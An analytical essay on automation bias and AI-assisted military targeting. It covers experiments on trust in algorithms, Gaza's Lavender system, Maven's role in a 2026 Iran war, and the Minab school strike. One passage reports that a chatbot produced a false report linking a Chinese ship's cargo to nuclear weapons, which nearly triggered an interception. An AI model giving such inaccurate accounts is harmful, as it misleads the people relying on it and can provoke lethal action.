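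This interaction was foreseeable, and a few weeks of trials on a small ship would probably have revealed the problem. The option to transfer control of each propeller separately added unnecessary complexity, so normal accident theory partly explains the accident. But Ding's theory explains why the complexity was there.

High-reliability theory only partly explains the accident. The crew were exhausted and lacked training on the system, as the theory would predict. But the theory also treats experienced operators' willingness to work around official procedures as a strength, and the captain was working around them. He had not understood some of the automatic functions during sea trials, so he had got used to running the ship in backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards.

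The Navy dismissed the ship's senior officers and kept the contractor, Northrop Grumman, which agreed to simplify the touch screens and add physical throttles. Ding complains that he has seen no evidence that crews will have a say in the redesign. This complaint is a little unfair, because physical controls were the crews' main request. Still, it would have been much better to ask them in 2008, when the Navy announced the contract, than to survey them after ten deaths.

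### Twelve hours in Kabul

If late contact with users causes accidents, earlier contact should prevent some. Ding tests this on the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the United States and its allies flew out more than 120,000 people in 17 days. The US Air Force assigned arrival and departure slots with software from Kessel Run, its in-house unit that builds programs in short cycles and revises them with their users. The Air Force had awarded an earlier effort to Lockheed Martin in 2006, but even after ten years that effort had involved users very little.

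The Kessel Run software began failing to load when the military planned 2,627 flights, more than it could handle. Liaison officers told the engineers what the planners needed, and the engineers tried their changes on a separate copy of the software first. Within 12 hours, they had made several repairs. The head of Kessel Run at the time said this would have been impossible if users had not seen the software until it was finished.

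Ding may well be right, but the airlift supports his theory less strongly than the McCain case does. It is one success, and nobody ran the same airlift with software built by the waterfall method. Ding argues that normal accident theory cannot fully explain the good result. But the engineers had 12 hours to make repairs, which is a lot of slack, and the theory predicts disasters only where there is very little. The Patriot crew had one minute, so Kessel Run's engineers could not have rewritten the software while the Tornado was approaching, however closely they had worked with that crew.

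The consequences of failure were also milder. A planning error might have sent an aircraft without a refuelling tanker and forced it to land in a country that would not accept its passengers. Ding himself doubts that continuous updating is suitable for systems such as nuclear command and control. A force that updates a missile battery every week may fix confusing screens sooner, but it has to keep repeating its safety tests.

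### Inevitable, but how often?

Scharre writes that failures in complex systems "may not be likely" but are inevitable over a long enough time. In that sense the claim is almost certainly true, but it is also true of simple machines. If Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties, the chance of at least one loss in a campaign of 41,000 sorties would be about 86%, assuming that mistakes are independent. Cutting the error rate to a tenth would reduce the chance to about 18%. Over ten such campaigns, the chance of at least one loss would again be 86%, but the expected number of losses would have fallen from 20 to two. The theory is therefore a good reason to plan for accidents, but not to stop trying to prevent them.

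Case studies can't be used to estimate the error rate, because researchers usually choose them after something has gone wrong. Ding picked accidents that other scholars had used to illustrate the rival theories, which makes his test harder to pass. But he did not include any software built by the waterfall method that worked safely for decades. All his cases are American, partly because he needed access to archives and interviewees.

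Hindsight also makes the evidence hard to judge, because engineers complain about most large projects and investigators look for the complaint that fits after an accident. Nobody has counted the warnings about other parts of Aegis that came to nothing, so it is hard to know whether Jaffe's argument with his managers was as prophetic as it now seems. Some of GAO's evidence avoids this problem because its auditors had finished their interviews about the testing of Aegis and other systems months before the Vincennes fired. They reported that the crews in Aegis tests could work out roughly when and from where the mock attacks would come.

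It is also seldom possible to know how many accidents would have happened without automation. Nobody knows how many friendly aircraft the crews in Iraq would have shot down by hand, or how many missiles they would have missed. The U.S. Army said in December 2004 that Patriot had "undoubtedly saved many lives". The Army had an interest in defending the system, but the claim is quite plausible. The two shootdowns killed three airmen, whereas the single Scud that Patriot failed to engage at Dhahran killed 28 soldiers. If Patriot had not been used in 2003 and even one of the nine missiles had hit a similar barracks, far more people could have died than the system killed by mistake.

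The software in all five cases was also mostly rule-based. Jaffe could point to a missing indicator, and Patriot's testers could describe the type of aircraft error they had seen. With a machine-learning model, there may be no such warning before an accident. Ding accepts that AI brings new risks, but argues that armed forces will still buy it as software, from contractors, through the same procurement system. Early trials with users should therefore still catch a confusing screen or a missing alert, but they are less likely to catch a mistake that the model makes only in conditions none of those users has met.

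## Do military users trust algorithms too much?

Some military users probably do trust algorithms too much, but no published experiment has measured how often serving crews follow bad advice from software. The closest experiment found that cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, followed an algorithm's wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of a similar age. Researchers have tested practising professionals in medicine, and even very experienced ones often followed wrong advice. People also reject good advice, which can do just as much harm, and the military experiments measure this poorly.

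### Missed errors and false alarms

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the software gave no alert, as when a guard overlooks a drone that the radar software hasn't marked. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong alert, as when the guard fires at a flock of birds that the software has labelled a drone.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured both kinds of error in 120 Australian medical students. Each student prescribed medicines for nine imaginary patients on a simulated hospital system, and every patient's list included one medicine unsafe for that patient. The software gave no alerts for three patients, correctly flagged the unsafe medicine for another three, and flagged a safe one instead for the remaining three. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally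 wrong and that they should always check them against the system's built-in drug reference.

| Alerts | Students missed the unsafe medicine | Students left out the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped a great deal, but wrong ones left patients worse off than no alerts. If students behaved the same way however often the software erred, alerts would need to be right for just over 41% of patients to reduce the number of unsafe medicines students missed, and for about 96% to avoid increasing the number of safe medicines they left out. Students without alerts rarely left out a safe medicine, so the software had little room to improve on them.

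An air-defence crew could face the same imbalance. Fairly unreliable software might help the crew notice more attackers but also make it more likely to fire at friendly aircraft.

### Reliable software, less checking

People may also check software less as it gets better. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed experiments from medicine and other fields. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the review found that people made significantly more of these errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly very high than with one whose accuracy varied. This is sometimes called the accuracy paradox, but the behaviour is understandable, since an analyst who has checked 200 alerts and found nothing wrong has a decent reason to skip the next check.

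Suppose a detector labels 1,000 vehicles a day and gets 90% of them right. An analyst catches 80 of its 100 mistakes, so 20 get through. The army then buys a detector that is right 99% of the time. The analyst relaxes and catches only two of its ten mistakes, so eight get through. Then the enemy changes its camouflage, and the detector's accuracy falls to 70%. It now makes 300 mistakes a day, and if the analyst still catches only a fifth of them, 240 get through. An analyst who still caught 80% would have let through 60. This is a poor reason to buy worse software, but it means that a long run of good results can leave a force badly prepared for a change in conditions.

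An experiment on radiologists shows how quickly such trust can form. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20%. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share still fell from 82% to 46%. Since every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the trust.

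A heavy workload may make over-reliance worse. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch the errors of a generally reliable system when they are doing several tasks at the end of a shift. Lyell and Magrabi's team found no effect from interruptions or from longer, more complicated cases. But their students were interrupted at most once per case and the patients were not real, so the result is weak evidence about a crew in its twelfth hour on duty.

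### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Most early research on automation bias concerned aviation and industrial control rooms. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested it in a military task by surveying 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then usually received an opinion from either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could keep or change their answer.

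Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with more, and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. In their view, beginners are averse to algorithms, people with some knowledge rely on them too much, and experts rely on them about the right amount.

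The drop among experts is less certain than it looks. The 16% figure appears to come from extending a fitted curve to the maximum score of 1 on the researchers' index of AI background, but the highest score in the summary statistics is 0.86. At that score, the published coefficients give a rate of about 19%, close to the beginners' rate.

Changing an answer is also weak evidence of bias, because the researchers counted every change, whether the advice was right or wrong. In five practice rounds, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by accepting a second opinion.

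An analysis in the appendix gives better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. For participants who had done badly in practice, it measures the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one. That share was about half among those with the least AI background and nearly 70% among those with the most.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment on 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Kahn also worked on the earlier comparison of Aegis and Patriot.

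Participants first learned to recognise aircraft by wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten timed trials, five easy and five hard. In the hard trials, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

The researchers randomly assigned each trial to one of nine conditions. In eight of them, the adviser was either a human analyst or an algorithm, was described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and gave either right or wrong advice. In the ninth, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

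Kahn and colleagues measured bias using only the easy trials in which an algorithm gave advice, because participants could check those aircraft against a guide. They counted switching to the wrong answer on the algorithm's advice as automation bias, and failing to switch to the right answer as algorithm aversion.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Automation bias, as a share of those trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
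| Automation bias when the advice was wrong, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Algorithm aversion, as a share of those trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Accuracy in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The rates of 3.9% and 9.0% understate the bias because they appear, from the number of trials, to include those in which the algorithm was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The adjusted rates cover only trials with wrong advice and control for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. On either measure, the cadets' rate was less than half the public's.

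The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the civilians changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Considering how well an adviser has been tested is sensible, but it could not help the cadets here because the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random.

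Those rates come from the paper's text, where cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time and civilians 11.6%. The paper's tables give 14% and 23%, with no explanation for the difference. Including the trials without advice, in which nobody could switch, wouldn't account for it, because that would lower the cadets' 14% only to about 12%. The figures in the text are roughly half those in the tables, as if half the switches had been left out. The tables are more likely to be right, because their 23% matches the rate in the original survey. In both versions, cadets switched roughly 60% as often as civilians, so the comparison holds even though the exact rates are uncertain.

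### Why the cadets may have done better

The cadets had less reason to defer to the algorithm because they were better at the task. Suppose an algorithm is right 80% of the time, friendly and enemy aircraft are equally common, and the algorithm's mistakes are independent of the participant's. The algorithm will be right in about 79% of its disagreements with a civilian who is right 52% of the time, but in only about 54% of its disagreements with a cadet who is right 77% of the time, so a cadet gains little by switching to its answer.

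Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference. But five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill, so skill could explain part of the difference.

The researchers suggest that West Point's training may have made the cadets less biased, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were more sceptical of it. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed. Yet in the adjusted analysis, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. Something else about the cadets may matter more, such as their military training or the kind of person who applies to West Point.

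The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI's mistakes familiar to many more people. All the cadets attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Women made up 28% of the cadets and 57% of the civilians. Only 45% of the cadets invited completed the survey.

The participants had little at stake. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course mark, and nobody would die if they were wrong. None of the participants had spent months working with a system that was almost always right, the situation in which the accuracy paradox should matter most. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, such as a radar operator missing an aircraft because no alarm sounded.

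Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The results are encouraging about young officers in training, but an experienced Patriot crew could behave quite differently, especially if commanders have written procedures instructing it to trust the computer. The fault would then lie more with those commanders than with any bias in the crew.

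### Rejecting good advice

Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. Their figures probably exaggerate the difference. They count algorithm aversion in 44.4% of all the cadets' trials. If the algorithm was right in half the trials, the cadets rejected good advice about 89% of the time, which is hard to believe. The count probably includes cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

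Kahn and colleagues do not report how accurate the first answers were. If they were as accurate as those in the practice rounds, cadets who needed correcting refused the correction about half of the time, and civilians about 80% of the time. By this rough estimate, the cadets were less averse to algorithms as well as less biased towards them, although the paper reports no difference in aversion. Even if the estimate is off, both groups seem to have turned down a lot of useful help.

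The medical students did the opposite. They overrode correct alerts for only 8% of patients but obeyed false ones for 64%. One possible reason is that participants in the aircraft experiment had worked out their own answer before they saw any advice, while the students were working through a list of requested medicines and had to give a reason to override an alert. If so, asking officers for a judgment before showing them the software's answer would reduce automation bias but might make them more likely to reject that answer when it is right.

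People can also stop trusting software too quickly. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that distrust grows after people see a system fail, even if it is normally very reliable. An analyst who is right 80% of the time and stops using a 95% accurate detector after one mistake will misidentify 15 more vehicles in every 100. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as a military example of this distrust, but the example is doubtful because the ship's Aegis system could not identify the aircraft's type.

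Surveys suggest that senior officers are wary of AI but not hostile to it. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He asked them to rate their trust in an AI-enabled technology that the Army was using in a large war. He randomly varied nine of its features, including its precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

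Officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and software shared control and 0.59 when the software was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 when civilian deaths were highest. Officers also trusted manually operated technology less than technology with shared control, so trust did not simply rise as automation decreased.

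Trust should rise with precision. But one officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Taken literally, that means doubting software even after it has proved better than people. In an earlier commentary, *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reported that service members question the merits of teaming people with machines. That sounds a little more skeptical than the ratings, many of which were around 0.65, above the midpoint of the scale.

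The officers were also rating hypothetical technology. An officer who reports distrust of autonomous weapons in a survey may still accept everything the software flags at the end of a night shift.

### When should an officer defer?

Calibrated trust means relying on software as much as its accuracy in the situation warrants. In the simplest case, there are two equally likely answers, mistakes in either direction are equally serious, and the person and the software make mistakes independently. The person should then defer to the software whenever it is more accurate than they are.

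In the earlier example, the detector is right 99% of the time over desert and 50% over a city. Suppose the analyst is right 80% of the time over both, and half of the images show desert and half show the city. An analyst who always accepts the detector's answer will be right 74.5% of the time, and one who always ignores it will be right 80% of the time. An analyst who knows where the detector works, and so accepts its answer over desert and ignores it over the city, will be right 89.5% of the time.

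The harm a mistake would do also matters. Suppose a crew considers shooting down a friendly aircraft ten times as bad as letting an enemy through. It should then fire only if it is more than 91% sure that the aircraft is hostile. If software that is right 95% of the time classifies an aircraft as an enemy and an operator who is right 80% of the time classifies it as a friend, the chance that it is an enemy is about 83%, assuming friendly and enemy aircraft are equally common. The crew should therefore hold its fire, even though the software is probably right.

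In practice, officers seldom have such figures. Crews may not get the feedback they would need to learn how accurate the software is in the current conditions, or how accurate they are themselves. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that soldiers can use software they don't fully understand if they have good practical judgment and a basic knowledge of how it works. This is a reasonable aim, since few soldiers will ever be able to inspect a neural network. But the paper offers no data, and the experienced radiologists presumably had good practical judgment too, yet they could not reliably use their intuition about mammograms to judge when to doubt the software.

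### Do scores, explanations and training help?

Software can be worth using even when users' trust in it is imperfectly calibrated. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, found that most studies of medical decision-support systems reported better performance overall, even though the systems introduced new errors. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment in which AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians reading knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. Preventing those would have raised accuracy to about 98%, a worthwhile gain but much smaller than the gain from using the software.

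Goddard and colleagues list confidence scores among the measures that can reduce automation bias. A score helps only if it matches the software's accuracy in the conditions at hand, and it may not persuade people who are reluctant to trust AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with above-average trust in AI were much more likely to change their answers when the algorithm had been extensively tested, but testing made less difference to people with below-average trust.

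Kahn and colleagues write that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. They say the best designs get users to check the output for themselves. Even then, some people look at all the information they need and still accept the wrong answer, which Lyell and Magrabi's team describe as "looking but not seeing".

Language models could make this harder, because they can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that the studies it covers did not test directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice, but the study doesn't show whether they would have been more sceptical of a recommendation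 without a justification.

Warnings seem to have a limited effect. The medical students missed most of the unsafe medicines when the alerts were wrong, even though they had been explicitly told to check. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested warnings on people choosing job candidates with the help of AI. In one task, participants who knew that the system made errors averaged 74 seconds on one set of detailed pages, against 48 for the control group. But this is weak evidence, because times varied widely within groups of only about 30 people. BrainFacts reports that reminding people of their responsibility for a hiring decision did not help, although Goddard and colleagues list emphasising accountability as a useful measure. Showing several separate ratings instead of one overall score helped.

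Training could let people see the software fail before they depend on it, but ordinary practice may not be enough. If a detector is right 99% of the time and a trainee works through 50 of its labels, the trainee has about a 61% chance of never seeing a mistake. Instructors could add mistakes on purpose, which would fit Lyell and Coiera's finding that people make fewer errors from trusting an aid too much when its accuracy varies. But a trainee who sees the detector fail one time in five, and then uses it where it fails one time in 100, may make needless checks or reject valid targets. Instructors therefore also need to tell trainees how often the detector fails in real use, and in what conditions.

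## What has happened where AI helps to choose targets?

AI has helped armed forces find and strike targets much faster, but in at least two recent cases US forces acted on information that was badly wrong. The public evidence does not show that software decided by itself to attack anyone in Gaza or Iran. Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from unnamed officials, and the governments involved have released few records that could confirm or refute it.

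### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel has used a system called Gospel to recommend buildings to bomb in Gaza, and another called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. Its military has been fairly open about Gospel. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the software had produced 100 in one day.

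Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that speed, a single officer could approve all 37,000 names in just over five 40-hour weeks, compared with nearly nine years at half an hour each.

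The officers also said that staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found Lavender right about 90% of the time. If they checked 300 names and found 30 wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between 7% and 13%, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people on the full list. But the staff presumably checked the names against other Israeli intelligence, which could be wrong too. According to Abraham's sources, commanders also changed the score a person needed to count as a militant, and a lower cut-off brought in people such as police officers and civil defence workers. An error rate measured one week might therefore be a poor estimate for the next week's list.

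The Israeli military disputes this account. It says it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The rules may require this examination even if some officers spent only 20 seconds on a name. Outsiders can't verify what Lavender does because Israel has not released the software or its records.

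In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, calls the reporting on Lavender politically contested but thinks it illustrates a real danger. Talbert distinguishes this danger, the triage trap, from automation bias, in which an officer can at least see the alternatives to the software's choice. In a triage trap, the software has already filtered out the alternatives, so the officer can only approve or refuse the one remaining target, and being more sceptical of the software would not reveal the others.

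Later reporting emphasized the orders more than the software. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that on the first day of the war the Israeli military had allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, far more than it usually accepted in earlier conflicts. Abraham's sources had described a similar limit of 15 or 20 for strikes on junior militants. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed but said its forces acted lawfully.

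A limit of 20 civilians per strike can matter more than the software's error rate. Suppose Lavender marks 100 men and is wrong about ten of them. A perfect system would have spared those ten, but the limit would still permit up to 2,000 bystander deaths in strikes on 100 real fighters. Most strikes would presumably kill fewer civilians than the limit allows.

### Thirty mistakes or ninety

Even a small error rate produces many mistakes when the list of targets is long. Suppose software recommends 3,000 targets and is right about 95% of them, which leaves 150 mistakes. If reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes, 30 remain. If they catch only 40%, 90 remain, although the software's accuracy hasn't changed.

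A heavier workload can cause that drop. In the table below, each reviewer works for ten hours, and the share of mistakes they catch falls from 80% to 40% when they have two minutes for each target instead of six.

| Recommendations | Reviewers | Minutes for each | Mistakes caught | Mistakes let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 6 | 80% | 10 of 50 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 2 | 40% | 90 of 150 |
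| 3,000 | 30 | 6 | 80% | 30 of 150 |

If the list triples but the number of reviewers doesn't change, nine times as many mistakes get through, because there are three times as many to catch and reviewers are three times as likely to miss each one. To get the number of missed mistakes back down to 30 with the same rushed reviewers, the developers would have to raise the software's accuracy from 95% to 98.3%. Even that might not be enough, since experiments suggest that people check software less as it becomes more reliable.

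The catch rates here are invented, and real rates would depend on what the reviewers could consult. An officer who has an hour but only one database to check may well miss a mistake in that database.

Reviewers who see only the recommendations also can't catch what the software leaves out. Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitored hotel cameras for the team playing the enemy. A man on the opposing team left by a side exit in a simple disguise with his head lowered, and the system gave that camera a lower priority. An analyst found him only after another sensor suggested that he had left. The analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk.

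### A thousand targets in a day

In February 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that Maven had helped to identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, calls this the first such public statement about individual US strikes. The strikes in Iraq and Syria hit more than 85 targets in one night. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

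The Pentagon has confirmed part of what Maven did in the war on Iran. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told a Palantir conference that Maven had built the shared picture of the battlefield, matched units to targets and proposed how to attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

Claude's role is less certain. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) says that Claude, working inside Maven, ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Citing The Washington Post, it adds that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites the same newspaper but says that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets.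 If Military Times is right, many of the first day's coordinates may have come from elsewhere.

One thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each target, because many people work at once and planners can prepare targets years in advance. Kane and Chaudhry put the opening tempo at more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. That is roughly a third of the first day's pace, so staff may have had more time for later targets, but Central Command has not published review times for either period.

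### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that at least 175 people had died. Later reports put the death toll at more than 150, including about 120 children. A preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault, according to a US official quoted by Michigan Public (2026), but the US government has not formally accepted responsibility.

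The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been inside the base's compound. Satellite images show that a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times. The school also had its own website.

An American intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, according to unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). But the analyst wrote the remark in a tool with no link to the official database from which US forces develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, and nobody updated the database. The missing link kept the correction from reaching the people who needed it, although links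 between systems can also spread mistakes.

The reported mistake at Minab was an old entry in a database that people maintained, so it could have happened without software misreading an image. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame. Military Times cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, that put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. That is a good reason to check Maven's labels, but it is a poor explanation for Minab.

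AI may still have contributed indirectly. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, since users can rely too heavily on software that works as intended if they wrongly assume that it also checks the data.

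The same officials also blamed the order for an overwhelming opening assault, which they said had left less time to finalise targets, and the Pentagon's cuts to staff who worked to protect civilians. Similar mistakes also happened before these tools existed. Lawfare, a legal and national security site, cites the US strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after US forces misidentified their targets. It argues that whether AI was used in targeting at Minab is not the main problem.

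A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that US forces had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This differs somewhat from the account about an outdated naval facility, but planners could have believed both that the building was still military and that a commander was inside. In either case, the mission thought the failure to confirm what the building was was reckless rather than merely negligent.

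Some doubt remains about whether AI had any part in the strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* says the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* quotes the senator as saying there was "no reason to believe" AI was involved in targeting in the war. Mehr is an Iranian agency, so the quotation needs some caution. If it is accurate, the senator's claim was too strong, because Stanley had publicly described Maven matching units to targets.

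The Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike could settle much of this. Investigators submitted it in April, according to the Los Angeles Times. Sources told The Straits Times that Pentagon officials plan to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Officials had described the inquiry as all but complete months earlier, but the Pentagon says it is still under way.

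### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

The error at Minab was in a database entry several years old, but in another case during the same war a chatbot made a new error. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story published in September, describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, which said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

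The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, its list of cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), this format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A commander might have questioned the same analysis if it had come directly from a chatbot.

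Four people told CNN that the military had then moved to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report. They called off the operation after discovering that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong.

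The check worked because the officials went back to the evidence. A second officer who read only the report would have seen the same false claim. An interception also gives commanders more chances to turn back than a missile strike does. But the check came very late, and TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that nobody has disclosed what earlier verification, if any, took place. What made the officials look more closely is also unclear, so the ship may have escaped partly by luck.

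No official has publicly confirmed the story. The Pentagon and the special operations headquarters in Hawaii, where the intelligence on the manifest originated, did not respond to CNN. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear link or misread an ambiguous entry in the manifest. Analysts could reduce misreadings by checking cargo terms with a specialist, but this would help less if the chatbot invented the link.

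This was probably not the only such mistake. *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, in The Maritime Executive, reports that CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before and that the armed services have no joint guidelines for catching them. Nobody has published how often such errors happen. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. But newer models may do better, and a quiz is a poor guide to how often an analyst with the manifest to hand would be misled.

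### More time to think?

The military's best argument for speed is that faster analysis leaves people more time for judgment. An advocate quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's March report said AI tools can turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". Talbert accepts that AI can improve judgment if people use it well. His example is a set of targeting tools that the US Air Force tested, which sped up the work while directing people's attention to the information that mattered.

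Whether people get that extra time depends on their commander. Suppose staff spend an hour on each target, 50 minutes gathering information and 10 minutes judging whether to strike, and software cuts the gathering to 5 minutes. If the commander keeps the number of targets the same, staff have 55 minutes to judge each one. If the commander keeps judgment at 10 minutes, each target takes 15 minutes and staff can process four times as many.

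At the start of the Iran war, commanders seem to have used at least part of the gain to strike more targets. The opening tempo was more than double that of 2003, and Bloomberg's sources said that the order for a large assault had left less time for final checks. There can be good military reasons for this, since missile launchers may move if the attacker waits. But that reason doesn't apply to buildings, so staff could have spent longer checking the school in Minab even if they had to hurry with the launchers.

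A person may approve each strike without using the extra time. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, says humans make the final decision on what to attack and when. Witnesses told Congress in September that such approval may not be enough to ensure human control, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Talbert also warns against the phrase "The AI already checked that".

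AI can also do some of the checking. According to Hindustan Times' account of the Bloomberg investigation, Palantir built tools after the Minab strike that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

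Such tools could be very useful, because software can compare thousands of old entries with new satellite images, and few headquarters have the staff to do this by hand. But a program that flagged only targets without a recent review might not have flagged the school, because staff had reviewed the building several times since 2019. To catch the mistake, the program would have had to compare the label "naval facility" with pictures of a playground, or find the analyst's remark in the other system.

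## What does a force lose if its algorithms become unavailable?

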